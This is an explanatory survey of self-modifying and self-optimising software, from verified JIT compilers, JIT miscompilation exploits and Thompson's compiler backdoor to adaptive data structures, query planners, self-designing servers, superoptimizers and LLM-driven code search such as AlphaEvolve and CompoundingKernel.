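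AI agents under Ebner's direction wrote the engine and the proof, about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean, in four weeks. By comparison, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Proofs that once required far too much work for a runtime compiler may now be practical. However, SafeJIT supports only part of JavaScript and has no thorough optimiser like TurboFan, and optimisers of that kind contain most of the bugs in real runtime compilers.

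The project also shows that a valid proof can miss a fault. On some processors, a program that writes new code has to clear the processor's cache of recent instructions, or the old code may run instead. SafeJIT requested this from the operating system but did not check whether the request succeeded. The first version of the proof still passed because its model of the processor had no instruction cache. An agent built on a different AI model reviewed the proof's assumptions and found the omission within minutes, along with an unrealistic limit on memory addresses. After Ebner's agents corrected the processor model, the proof failed until they fixed the engine.

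### Miscompilation and attacks

A miscompilation occurs when a compiler produces code that behaves differently from the original program. Often the result is just a wrong answer, but in a browser it can be much worse, because anyone who runs a website can choose the program that the compiler receives.

Groß (2025), in *JS Engine Security in 2025*, describes a function that takes a position `i` and a value `m`. The function checks that `i` lies within a list of 100 items, converts `m` to a number, and multiplies that number by item `i`. The compiler adds its own safety check just before the function reads the list, then removes it as redundant because the function has already checked `i`. But in JavaScript an object can include its own code for converting it to a number. An attacker passes 42 for `i` and, for `m`, an object whose conversion code empties the list. The function then reads item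 42 of the emptied list and gets whatever else is in that memory.

Writing the compiler in a safer language wouldn't help here, because the compiler handles its own memory correctly and the mistake is in its reasoning about the program it is compiling. V8's developers report that every Chrome exploit caught in use between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays pages, and that 60 per cent of those flaws were in V8. Historically, about half of the exploited V8 bugs affected one of its compilers. Groß more recently also counted about half, and found that the simplest compilers were rarely at fault. The danger therefore seems to come much more from speculation and the removal of checks than from translation itself.

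Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute a smaller share to optimisation in *When Flaws Cascade*, tracing about 19 per cent of 241 serious vulnerabilities in four JavaScript engines to faulty optimisation algorithms. However, they count wrong guesses about types and ranges separately, and compilers make many of those guesses, so the two findings are compatible. Attackers still find flaws in V8. In September 2026 Google patched a V8 flaw that was already being exploited, the sixth such flaw in Chrome that year (Constantin, 2026, *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw*). It patched another less than a week later (The News International, 2026, *Google fixes Chrome security flaw already being used against users*). Either flaw could lie outside the compilers, since V8 has many other parts.

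Memory that is both writable and executable makes such a flaw easier to exploit. A runtime compiler has to write machine code to memory and then run it. If that memory is writable and executable at the same time, an attacker who can write to it can replace the compiler's output with their own instructions, and the processor will run them. SafeJIT never allows both at once. It writes the code into ordinary memory, has the operating system make that memory executable and read-only, and never makes it writable again. Groß mentions this separation as one of the protections a browser could adopt if it ran without its compilers, though running without them would reduce its speed by 5 to 90 per cent.

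A successful attack moves the classification's boundary between the writable part and the fixed part, because a script that should be able to change only its own data can now change the engine. For that reason, *The V8 Sandbox*, a 2026 talk about the engine, describes a defence that doesn't depend on the optimiser being correct. V8 confines the memory that scripts use to a separate region, so that corruption there should not reach the rest of the browser.

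### Viruses that preserve their own meaning

Even a compiler that works perfectly does not make a program safe. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves using much the same methods as a compiler.

Antivirus software has long recognised viruses by signatures, which are runs of bytes that appear in every copy. A polymorphic virus avoids this by encrypting its main part with a different key each time it copies itself. Suppose one byte of the virus is 01000001, and the encryption flips each digit that lines up with a 1 in the key. The key 00010011 turns the byte into 01010010, and the key 01111010 turns it into 00111011. Applying the same key again restores the original. Two copies can therefore have almost no bytes in common on disk but be identical once decrypted. The short decryption routine has to stay unencrypted so that it can run, so the virus varies that as well, for example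 by adding instructions that have no effect.

A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body, so it doesn't need encryption. It might set a register to zero by subtracting the register from itself instead of loading a zero, swap the roles of two registers, or reorder instructions that don't depend on one another. Compilers make all of these changes too, to speed up programs. The code that does the rewriting is part of the virus, so it is rewritten too. The new version makes the same kinds of change as the old one, so later copies are no better at rewriting than the first.

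If the original program deletes files, every rewritten copy does too. If someone replaced the part that deletes files with one that displays a greeting, the same rewriter would produce harmless variants. Software companies use similar techniques to make their products harder to copy or reverse-engineer. Mavrogiannopoulos, Kisserli and Preneel (2011), who classified these methods, note that self-modifying code offers no provable level of protection, though people generally assume that it makes attacks take more effort.

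The harm therefore comes from the payload, the part of the virus that does the damage. Rewriting helps a virus escape detection for longer and so reach more computers, but it doesn't increase what the virus can do on each one. A scanner that treated all self-rewriting code as malicious would have to block every modern browser.

### Thompson's compiler

So far the source code has served as the standard for what a program is supposed to do. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a compiler can undermine that standard. His argument has three stages.

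The first stage is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Writing such a program is a well-known puzzle, and the program can include any amount of extra material.

The second stage shows that a compiler can pass on information that its source code no longer contains. The C compiler is itself written in C. Programmers write `\n` in C for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler's source has a rule that amounts to "for `\n`, produce `\n`". The rule omits the character's numerical code, which the existing compiler fills in. To add a new symbol, `\v`, for a vertical tab, Thompson first has to write the number 11 into the source and compile it. He can then replace the 11 with `\v` and compile again. From then on, each compiler passes the number to the next, although it no longer appears in the source.

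In the third stage Thompson uses the same trick for an attack. He adds code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and miscompiles it, so that it accepts a password of his choosing as well as the correct one. Anybody who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he adds a second piece of code that recognises the compiler itself and inserts both pieces into it, using the self-copying method from the first stage. He compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes both additions from the source. Whenever someone uses the installed compiler to compile the clean source, the new compiler still contains both additions.

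Thompson concluded that checking source code cannot protect someone who uses untrusted tools, and that the same attack would work from an assembler or the instructions built into a processor. He credited the idea to an Air Force review of an earlier operating system, Multics. David Wheeler later described a countermeasure in his doctoral dissertation. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares that output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If the second compiler is free of the trap, and compiling the same source always produces the same bits, any difference reveals the trap.

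Thompson's compiler preserves the meaning of most programs but changes the meaning of two. Someone who classified it from its source would wrongly call it meaning-preserving. Ebner's proof avoids part of this problem because it examines the bytes of the finished engine and doesn't rely on the C compiler that produced them. If that compiler had inserted code that corrupted memory, the proof would fail. But the proof could not rule out inserted code that accepted an extra password, because the theorem is about crashes and such code would not cause one.

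## Restructuring a program for performance

A runtime compiler follows rules that its developers checked in advance, and it measures a program mainly to find which parts are worth compiling and what kinds of value they handle. Other systems time or count what a program does in order to choose among several layouts, algorithms or components that people have written or approved. Like a compiler's translations, these candidates are supposed to give the same outputs, but which one is fastest depends on how people use the program.

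### Switching between a list and a hash table

Suppose a program stores *n* names and often has to look one up. It could keep them in a list and search from the start, which takes about *n*/2 steps on average. Or it could use a hash table, which uses each name to calculate where in memory to store it, so a lookup takes about the same number of steps however many names there are. If that number is 20, the two methods take the same number of steps when *n*/2 = 20, so the program should use the list below 40 names and the hash table above 40.

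Real libraries have crossovers like this. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) compares data structures in GLib, a library for C programs. A balanced tree outperformed a hash table on smaller workloads because hashing has a high fixed overhead, but the hash table performed better on larger ones.

Suppose the number of names alternates between 39 and 41, with 100 lookups at each size, and converting one structure into the other takes five steps per name, or about 200 steps. A program that always switches to the faster structure takes 1,950 steps for the lookups at 39 names and 2,000 at 41, plus 200 for each switch, an average of 2,175 steps per 100 lookups. Keeping either structure throughout would average 2,000, so switching makes the program almost 9 per cent slower.

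One way to prevent repeated switching is to use two separate thresholds. The program changes to the hash table only when *n* rises above 50, and back to the list only when *n* falls below 30. Between those sizes it keeps its current structure, which wastes at most five steps per lookup.

Another fix is to delay the switch. The program keeps a running total of the steps the other structure would have saved, subtracts steps when the current structure is the better one, and never lets the total fall below zero. It switches only when the total reaches the number of steps a switch takes. In the alternating workload, the total climbs to 50 and drops back to zero, so the program never switches. If the set suddenly grows to 1,000 names, each lookup in the list takes 480 extra steps, and after 11 lookups the total passes the 5,000 steps needed to convert it.

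The delay is like waiting until the break-even point to compile a function. Arnold, Fink and colleagues (2003), in *A Survey of Adaptive Optimization in Virtual Machines*, equate this rule with the ski-rental problem, in which someone who doesn't know how often they will ski rents skis until the fees add up to the price of a pair, then buys.

Neither fix helps if the program's measurements don't reflect its actual workload. Suppose it checks *n* only overnight, when it has ten names, and so keeps the list through a day when it has 10,000. Each lookup then takes 5,000 steps instead of 20. When a runtime compiler guesses a type wrongly, a guard fails and the program falls back to slower code. No such guard detects a bad choice of data structure, so the program keeps running slowly while still giving correct answers.

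### Profiles from earlier runs

In profile-guided optimisation, developers run a program on sample inputs, record which parts run most often, and use that record, called a profile, to recompile the program. The profile can come from counters inserted into the program or from sampling it as it runs (Liu, Huang and colleagues, *From Profiling to Optimization*, 2025). The compiler can then place the busiest code together in memory and inline frequently called functions, which means copying their bodies into the code that calls them.

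Smith, in *Overcoming the Challenges to Feedback-Directed Optimization*, presents this as a way to recover some of the speed that a program usually loses by handling many situations rather than a few. He cites tests of a commercial compiler around 2000 in which using profiles made a standard set of programs 17 per cent faster on average than the compiler's most aggressive ordinary setting did. He adds that the method works well only when people use the program in the way the profile recorded.

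*Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* directly tests that condition. The researchers generated four programs of increasing size, profiled each on one path through its branches, and then ran it on increasingly different paths. On paths close to the profiled one, the programs often ran about twice as fast as versions compiled without a profile. For the three smaller programs, this advantage gradually disappeared as the paths diverged. The largest program had the greatest speedup on its profiled path, more than 2.2 times, but on distant paths it was slower than the version without a profile. These programs are artificial, so the size of the loss may not carry over to ordinary software. Arnold and colleagues mention a study of interactive programs in which using a different person's profile reduced performance by up to 9 per cent.

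Sample inputs can also be much less typical than they look. Madhav (2026), in *Control-Flow Profiling for Workload Representativeness*, compared the short training runs from standard processor benchmarks with the full runs they stand in for. For a fluid-dynamics program, the training run reached all the code that mattered in the full run. For a program that designs logic circuits, the code it reached accounted for only 48.8 per cent of the full run's activity. Runs that reach the same code can still divide their time very differently. Two full-size runs of the circuit program shared over 99.9 per cent of their activity by this measure, but the distributions of their time overlapped by only about 14 per cent.

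A program can avoid some of this by collecting the profile while it does its real work. A virtual machine interprets and compiles Java programs as they run, and many virtual machines use adaptive optimisation, in which current measurements guide how much effort goes into optimising each part. Jikes RVM, a research virtual machine, estimates that a function will run for as long again as it already has. If a function has run for two seconds, the estimate is two more. If recompiling it would take 0.3 seconds and double its speed, the remaining work would take 1.3 seconds instead of two, so the system recompiles it. Arnold and colleagues report that inlining guided by such live profiles improved Java performance by roughly 10 to 17 per cent in several studies.

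Live profiles take time to collect, which slows a program's first seconds. Veresov and Rose (2024), in *JEP draft*, proposed that Java save the profile from a training run and load it at the next start. They state that the training run has to be a good guide to later ones. Java keeps profiling during the later runs, so it can correct a poor start. The feature was scheduled for version 25 of Java's development kit, according to a post on Inside Java, *JEP targeted to JDK 25* (2025).

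Most adaptive optimisation of this kind still counts as runtime compilation, because the profile only guides the translation. Arnold and colleagues describe an experimental version of Jikes RVM that comes closer to restructuring. It could switch between very different garbage collectors (the routines that reclaim unused memory) as a program's behaviour changed.

### Timing the candidates

Autotuned numerical libraries choose between versions of their code by measuring them. To multiply large matrices quickly, a program works on small square blocks that fit in the processor's cache. With eight-byte numbers and a 32-kilobyte cache, three blocks of *b* × *b* numbers fit if 3 × 8 × *b*<sup>2</sup> ≤ 32,768, so *b* can be at most 36. But the cache also has to hold other data, and the best size depends on how the processor fetches and combines numbers. ATLAS, a library for linear algebra, therefore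 times different block sizes and code variants during installation and keeps the fastest.

Arnold and colleagues call this empirical optimisation, and describe a system named ADAPT that continues it while the program runs. For each important loop, ADAPT keeps the best version found so far while it tests an experimental version built with different settings. A person still has to specify the possible optimisations beforehand.

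Self-tuning numerical libraries also may not preserve a program's meaning exactly, because computers round fractions. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Changing the block size can change the order in which numbers are added, so the last digits of the output may differ. Most users accept this, but someone who needs identical results on two computers may have to turn the tuning off.

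### Query planners

A database query specifies which data to return but not how to find it. The query planner generates several plans, each a sequence of operations such as scanning a table or matching two tables against each other. It estimates how much work each plan would take, and the database runs the one with the lowest estimate. The chosen plan is effectively a small program that the database generates for that query and then interprets.

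The planner usually can't time the candidates, because running them all would take longer than answering the query. It relies on estimates of how many rows each step will produce, and these can be badly wrong. *Risk-Aware GPU-Assisted Cardinality Estimation for Cost-Based Query Optimizers* (2025) lists several causes, including out-of-date statistics and columns that the planner wrongly treats as independent. Suppose 1 per cent of customers live in Paris and 1 per cent have a French postcode beginning with 75, the prefix for Paris. A planner that multiplies the two shares estimates that one customer in 10,000 matches both, when the true figure is close to one in 100.

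According to *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025), errors in estimated row counts are much larger than errors in the formulas that turn those counts into costs. *PLANSIEVE* (2025) cites a test query that took up to 5.84 times as long because of one wrong estimate. Replacing the formula with a trained model does not easily fix the problem. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (2025) tested several such models with the true row counts, and even the best did worse than a rescaled version of the traditional formula that used estimated counts.

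An outage at Clerk, a company that handles sign-ins for other companies' websites, shows how a small error can cause a widespread failure. Clerk's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the outage to one column of a PostgreSQL database in which 99.9996 per cent of the values were empty. PostgreSQL estimates the share of empty values from a random sample of rows. With only four filled values per million, a sample of 100,000 rows would miss all of them about two times in three. On 19 February 2026 an automatic update drew a sample with no filled values, so PostgreSQL treated the column as entirely empty. It switched to a query plan that would have been fast if part of the query had returned nothing, but that part returned over 17,000 rows. The query ran so often that it used nearly all the database's resources, and Clerk's servers rejected more than 95 per cent of requests.

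Clerk's engineers first blamed a customer whose traffic had surged and blocked that customer, then found that the surge came from retries after Clerk's own failures. Service recovered after about 90 minutes, when the engineers made PostgreSQL draw a new sample and the planner returned to its earlier plan. They later enlarged the sample and rewrote the query so that the choice of plan no longer depended on the sample.

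This can happen even when the data doesn't change. In *unstable query plan on pg 16,17,18*, a 2026 discussion on a PostgreSQL mailing list, Attila Soki describes a query that sometimes takes 17 to 20 seconds and sometimes 5 to 18 minutes. On an idle copy of the database, resampling one table sometimes changed the plan. Andrei Lepikhov replied that this was normal because the sampling is random, and that it can change a query's running time up to tenfold. A margin like the one between 30 and 50 names would prevent some of these plan changes, but not one caused by an estimate as wrong as Clerk's.

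### A web server that chooses its own parts

Porter, Faulkner Rainford and Rodrigues-Filho (*Self-Designing Software*, Communications of the ACM, 2025) apply the same approach to whole programs. They build a program from small blocks. Each block declares the set of functions it offers, called an interface, and any interfaces it needs from other blocks. For example, a cache stores recently used data for quick access and offers the functions `put` and `get`. Several caches can offer these functions but use different rules to discard old items.

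A controlling program, the meta-composer, starts from the block where the target program begins. It finds every block that could supply each interface needed there, then does the same for those blocks until it has listed all the complete designs. The best-documented example from Porter, Grieves and colleagues is a web server, which they tested in *REX* (2016). The server has two ways of handling simultaneous visitors. With either one, it can send files as they are, compress them by one of two methods, cache them with one of six caches, or both compress and cache them. That makes 1 + 2 + 6 + 12 = 21 options for each way of handling visitors, and 2 × 21 = 42 designs in total.

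To change design, the system uses a hot swap, which replaces a block while the program keeps running. It loads the new block, briefly holds any new calls to the old one, redirects them, and lets them continue. If the new block needs information stored in the old one, the system first waits for calls in progress to finish. For instance, a block that reads a file has to pass its position in the file to its replacement, which would otherwise start from the beginning.

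Switching between two designs can be unsafe even if each passes its tests, because a badly timed swap can leave the program in a mixture of states that neither design could reach alone. Porter's group wrote a programming language, Dana, whose rules make such mixtures very hard to create. On a fully loaded server, changing the design took 1.35 seconds on average and 5.8 seconds at worst, but most of that time was spent preparing and waiting. The longest pause in the server's own work was less than 0.4 milliseconds.

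The objective was fast responses, so the system ran each design it tested for ten seconds and scored it as one divided by the average response time. Testing all 42 designs once would take 420 seconds, so the researchers had the system estimate each block's contribution instead. The estimate for a design starts from a baseline score and adds a number for each block that differs from the baseline. The full model has 11 numbers: the baseline, one for the other way of handling visitors, three for the combinations of caching and compression, one for the second compression method and five for the other caches. Testing one design therefore also improves the estimates for every design that shares a block with it.

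The system picks the next design by Thompson sampling. It draws a random value for each of the 11 numbers, favouring values that fit the results so far, and runs the design that would score best if those values were correct. It often picks designs that have done well, but sometimes picks designs with little evidence, because a wide range of values is still plausible for them. The system gradually shifts from exploring to using the best design.

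Before testing the learning, Porter and colleagues ran every design on twelve kinds of request. The table gives average response times in milliseconds for the fastest design of each type on five of those kinds of request.

| Requests | No caching or compression | Caching | Caching and compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large text file, little variety | 11.94 | 9.56 | 0.70 |
| Small text file, little variety | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
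| Large text files, rotating among 20 | 19.27 | 19.66 | 3.04 |
| Small text files, rotating among 20 | 1.25 | 2.93 | 2.52 |
| Large images, rotating among 20 | 156.50 | 156.64 | 157.66 |

No design is fastest in every row. Caching halves the response time for small text files when most requests are alike, but more than doubles it when requests rotate among 20 files. The researchers traced the slowdown to caches built on hash tables. Their hash function sent several files to the same place, so the cache had to search through them one by one, which took longer than reading the disk. The "constant 20 steps" of a hash table therefore also depends on the data, and a program that treated 20 as fixed would switch at the wrong size.

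Starting with no measurements, the system found very good designs for small text files in about 50 seconds. Large text files took about 200 seconds, partly because the server completed fewer requests in each ten-second window. The researchers had also adjusted the starting assumptions for the large-file test because the original ones didn't suit the slower responses. On a recorded workload from a NASA web server, where the mix of requests kept changing, results improved steadily until about the fortieth window, or 400 seconds. Trying every design once would have taken about as long, so the method's advantage came mostly on steady workloads.

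Another test changed the type of request every ten windows, which posed the same problem as the list that hovers around 40 names, but on a larger scale. Without a record of request types, the system kept unlearning and relearning and showed no clear improvement. The researchers then added a classifier that sorted requests by how varied they were and how much text they contained, so that the system could keep separate estimates for each situation. After the first two changes, the system almost always chose well, except during the one window after each change when it was detecting the new pattern. But the researchers had picked those two features by hand because they expected them to matter for caching and compression. Nine years later, *Self-Designing Software* still lists automatic classification as an unsolved problem.

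The choice of objective matters as much as the measurements. The 2025 article also describes a video player whose blocks include renderers of different quality. If the objective were only the time to draw each frame, the system would tend to choose the crudest renderer, so the objective also includes picture quality. The renderers produce different outputs, so the player preserves meaning only in the loose sense that any of its pictures would be acceptable.

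### A menu written by people

The web server can only choose from its 42 designs, however well it learns. A seventh cache would raise the number to 2 × (1 + 2 + 7 + 14) = 48, but a person would have to write it. A program with 20 interfaces and five blocks for each would have 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 95 trillion, designs. Trying them all at ten seconds each would take about 30 million years, though the block-by-block model would need only 81 numbers. This search space is also closed, because people supplied all the parts that make up its designs.

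The web server therefore has much the same limits as a runtime compiler. It can only serve web pages with any of the 42 designs, and once it has found the best one for a workload, searching again gains nothing.

People may have approved every part without checking every combination. Porter and colleagues assume for simplicity that all the designs are valid, and suggest that automated tests could check each one before the system uses it. There are 95 trillion designs, too many to test in advance, so the tests would have to run when the system is about to try a new one.

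The approach also needs alternatives to choose from. In a blog post on *REX*, Adrian Colyer (2016) found the core idea interesting but the claims somewhat grand, and asked who has many versions of the same component. Programming libraries do contain several kinds of sorting routine and cache, which partly answers the objection. *Self-Designing Software* concedes that it is hard to predict which new versions will be useful, and describes early work on generating some automatically through genetic improvement, which mutates existing code and keeps the versions that score best. A system that can add these versions is no longer limited to a fixed set of components written by people.

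## Searching for code to do one narrow job

Unlike the web server, which uses ready-made parts, a narrow code search generates new programs, scores them on a job that someone outside the system has set, and keeps the best. Most of these tools work on other people's programs, so they count as self-modifying only when their results go into the software that the tools themselves run on.

The main difficulty is the number of candidates. With 100 possible instructions, there are 100<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> programs of length four and 10<sup>16</sup> of length eight. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need 100 seconds for the first set and about 317 years for the second. Any practical method therefore has to skip nearly all of the candidates.

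| | Search space | How it proposes programs | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superoptimizer | Short sequences of machine instructions | Listing them in order, or random changes | Same outputs as the original, then speed or length |
| Synthesis from examples | Programs in a small special-purpose language | Working backwards from the examples | Fit to the examples, then simplicity |
| Genetic improvement | Edited versions of a working program | Deleting, copying and swapping lines | Tests, then time or memory use |
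| Automated repair | Edited versions of a faulty program | Edits near the suspected fault | A test that fails and others that already pass |

### Superoptimizers

A compiler improves code by applying rules, so it can miss a short program that none of its rules leads to. A superoptimizer searches directly for the shortest or fastest sequence of instructions that gives the same outputs as an existing one. Massalin's 1987 superoptimizer, which gave the method its name, found a four-instruction routine for the sign function, which returns 1 for positive numbers, 0 for zero and −1 for negative numbers.

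An ordinary routine would compare the number with zero and jump to one of three answers, but Massalin's contains no comparisons or jumps. It uses two registers, A and B, and the carry, a single digit that becomes 1 when an addition overflows or a subtraction borrows. The number starts in A, and the routine leaves the answer in B.

| Instruction | A starts at 5 | A starts at 0 | A starts at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
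| Add A to itself | A = 10, carry 0 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = −10, carry 1 |
| Subtract B and the carry from B | B = 0, carry 0 | B = 0, carry 0 | B = −1, carry 1 |
| Replace A with 0 − A − carry | A = −10, carry 1 | A = 0, carry 0 | A = 9, carry 1 |
| Add B and the carry to B | B = 1 | B = 0 | B = −1 |

The processor stores a negative number with a leading 1, so doubling it always produces a carry. Few programmers would think of this routine, but a search through every four-instruction program will find it.

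Pruning lets a superoptimizer search longer programs by skipping any sequence that contains a wasteful part, such as two instructions that cancel out. If that leaves 20 choices at each step instead of 100, there are 20<sup>8</sup> (about 26 billion) programs of length eight, and testing them all would take seven hours instead of 317 years. Testing is fast because most wrong programs fail on the first input or two, and only programs that pass every test need a proof.

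Strictly speaking, a superoptimizer belongs under performance-driven restructuring because it requires that proof. But its search is more like the other methods in this section, because nearly every program it considers is wrong and only the evaluator keeps the wrong ones out.

For longer sequences, even a pruned list is too long to search. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) lists the alternatives that researchers tried before language models, including genetic search and Monte Carlo sampling, a kind of random search. STOKE, a superoptimizer that Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken published in 2013, uses Monte Carlo sampling. It changes a program at random and penalizes the result for wrong output digits and slowness. It always accepts a change that lowers the penalty, and it accepts one that raises the penalty by *d* with probability e<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>, where *T* sets how tolerant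 the search is. If *T* is 10, it accepts an increase of 10 with a probability of 37 per cent and an increase of 50 with a probability of 0.7 per cent. Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape a program that no single change can improve, but it may never find the best program.

### Programs from examples

Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, writes small text-handling programs from examples. If a user types "Smith" next to "Ann Smith", it tries to fill in the rest of the column. It searches for programs in a small language for cutting up and joining text. It can also work backwards from the output. "Smith" starts at the fifth character of the input, so the search only needs to consider expressions that pick out that position.

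Many programs fit this example, including "take the last word", "take the second word", "take the last five characters" and "always write Smith". A second example, "Bob Lee Jones" giving "Jones", rules out the second word and the constant, but not the last five characters, which would turn "Eva Li" into "va Li". Because the examples don't narrow the choice to one program, synthesis systems also rank the remaining ones, usually by preferring simple or common programs.

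### Editing a program that already exists

Genetic improvement starts from working software and searches for edits to it, a much smaller space than that of all programs of the same length. A 1,000-line program allows 1,000 ways to delete one line and about a million ways to copy one line to another place. Pairs of these edits number about half a trillion, too many to test but far fewer than the possible 1,000-line programs. Most of the code also stays as people wrote it. William Langdon and Mark Harman used the method on Bowtie2, a 50,000-line program that matches DNA sequences, and reported that their version ran 70 times faster on average on the kind of data they were interested in, with results at least as good.

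Automated repair uses similar edits to try to fix bugs. The user supplies a failing test that exposes the bug and passing tests that check what the program should keep doing. GenProg, an influential early system, concentrates its edits on lines that run during the failing test, especially those that don't run during the passing ones. It copies the code it inserts from elsewhere in the same program, assuming that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote a similar one somewhere else.

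Most random edits are still useless. Someone also has to decide in advance which kinds of edit to allow, and Novikov and colleagues point out that such rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a given field. A language model can replace the rules. It has been trained on a great deal of code, so it can suggest edits that nobody listed, such as keeping a table of earlier results. This greatly reduces the number of attempts. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that used small models to evolve single functions of up to 20 lines, needed millions of model outputs. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on files of hundreds of lines and needs thousands.

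### How AlphaEvolve works

A user gives AlphaEvolve a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and a function called `evaluate` that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The user also marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* calls these blocks mutable and the code around them immutable.

In each round, AlphaEvolve picks one program from a database as the parent and several others as inspiration. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, from which a model generates edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs `evaluate` on the result, and adds the new program and its scores to the database. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and so produced many ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones.

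If the database supplied only the top-scoring program, the search would soon be making small variations on a single idea. The database therefore preserves some variety, with a method based partly on keeping the best program of each kind and partly on "islands", populations that evolve mostly separately.

The evaluator can be a few lines of code that check a mathematical object, or a job that trains a machine-learning model. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible. To save time, AlphaEvolve can run easy tests first and reject weak candidates before running harder ones. If a one-minute test rejects 90 per cent of candidates and the full test takes 100 minutes, 1,000 candidates take 11,000 minutes instead of 100,000. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. Scoring programs on several measures often helped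 even when the user cared about only one, possibly because programs that do well in different ways give the model more varied material.

The researchers tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time in a search for faster matrix multiplication. Results got worse when they always started from the original program instead of evolving it, left out background information, allowed changes to only one function, or used only a small model. Results also got worse without "meta prompts", which are instructions that the model writes for itself and that AlphaEvolve evolves alongside the programs.

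### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and nobody had found a general method that used fewer and also worked on larger matrices split into blocks. AlphaEvolve found the new method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. It started from a standard search program and changed it 15 times. The evaluator rounded every number in a proposed method to a whole or half number, so that a method that was only approximately right could not score.

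The saving in multiplications grows with matrix size because each entry can itself be a smaller matrix. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has five levels of 4 × 4 blocks, so the number of multiplications falls to (48/49)<sup>5</sup> of its previous value, a reduction of about 10 per cent. The total time could fall by less, since extra additions also take time.

On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Some improvements were tiny. For instance, it fitted 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, up from the previous record of 592.

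Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. In the table, a kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a specialised chip, and a TPU is Google's AI chip.

| Target | What changed | How Google checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | The formula that ranks machines | Simulation, recent workloads kept out of the search, then measurement in use | Recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources on average |
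| Matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | The rule that splits matrices into blocks | Timing on TPUs, with half of the matrix shapes kept out of the search | Kernel 23 per cent faster on average, training time down 1 per cent |
| FlashAttention kernel, part of running a language model | Code that a compiler had already optimised | Random inputs, then review by experts | Kernel 32 per cent faster, surrounding steps 15 per cent faster |
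| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Unneeded binary digits | Verification and review by the chip's designers | Less circuitry, though a later design tool also caught the waste |

The job-assignment formula gives each machine a score of −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*), where *c* is the share of the machine's free processors that a job needs and *m* is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine scores −3 if the job needs half of both, and −4.875 if the job needs half the processors but an eighth of the memory. The second machine scores lower because the job would take much more of its processors than of its memory, which could leave memory free with no processors to use it. An engineer can read the formula and see why it works, which is one reason Google preferred it to a neural network.

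In these two cases the search could hardly have broken anything. The formula only ranks machines that can already run the job, and the block-splitting rule doesn't affect what the kernel computes. Google had limited what the search could change so much that a bad candidate would be slow but still correct.

Google has since used AlphaEvolve much more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs, and reports that the system took two days to find better rules for discarding cached data, a job that had previously taken people months. AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), the post that announced its first release to them.

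Other groups have matched some of AlphaEvolve's results with simpler or more open systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version of the approach, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that makes one model call per round and has no database of past programs. The script broke ten circle-packing records at a cost of $28. Much of AlphaEvolve's machinery seems optional, at least on problems with quick, exact evaluators.

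### A thousand agents writing kernels

One of the strongest systems of 2026 is Amazon's CompoundingKernel, which writes kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip. Qu, Wang and colleagues tested it in *CompoundingKernel* (2026) on SOL-ExecBench, a set of 235 problems from real AI models. On 11 November 2026 it ranked first on all three public leaderboards it had entered. On average, its kernels ran 4.4 times as fast as the benchmark's own optimised versions, although two were slower.

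AlphaEvolve prompts a model for an edit and then tests it. CompoundingKernel gives each edit to an agent, which can write, compile and time code repeatedly until it has a correct kernel. A second agent, the controller, reads the archive of earlier kernels for the problem, chooses one as the parent, and tells the first agent what to try. Both agents use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which the search never changes. More than a thousand agents ran at once.

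The controller can build on a kernel that isn't the fastest, so it can follow routes that a search always building on the current best would miss. In one problem, the best kernel had reached 9.71 times the baseline speed when the controller asked for a completely different way of computing one step. The first attempt ran at only 1.52 times the baseline, but two attempts later the new design reached 13.97 times, and its descendants eventually reached 27.36. For about a third of the problems, the final kernel had an ancestor at least 10 per cent slower than the best one available at the time.

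The controller's judgement mattered less than this example suggests. Qu and colleagues compared the controller with a fixed formula for choosing parents. Over 24 hours the controller did better on 35 of 38 problems, but it had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, it did better on only 15. Extra attempts also brought rapidly diminishing returns, as the first 2 per cent of candidates produced 81 per cent of the total improvement in score.

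### Whether AlphaEvolve has closed a loop

In a closed loop, the changes a system keeps also alter its improver, which affects the changes it makes later. AlphaEvolve, whose improver is mainly Gemini, found a faster kernel for training Gemini. Novikov and colleagues describe this as a new case of Gemini optimising its own training, but add that the gains are moderate and each cycle takes months.

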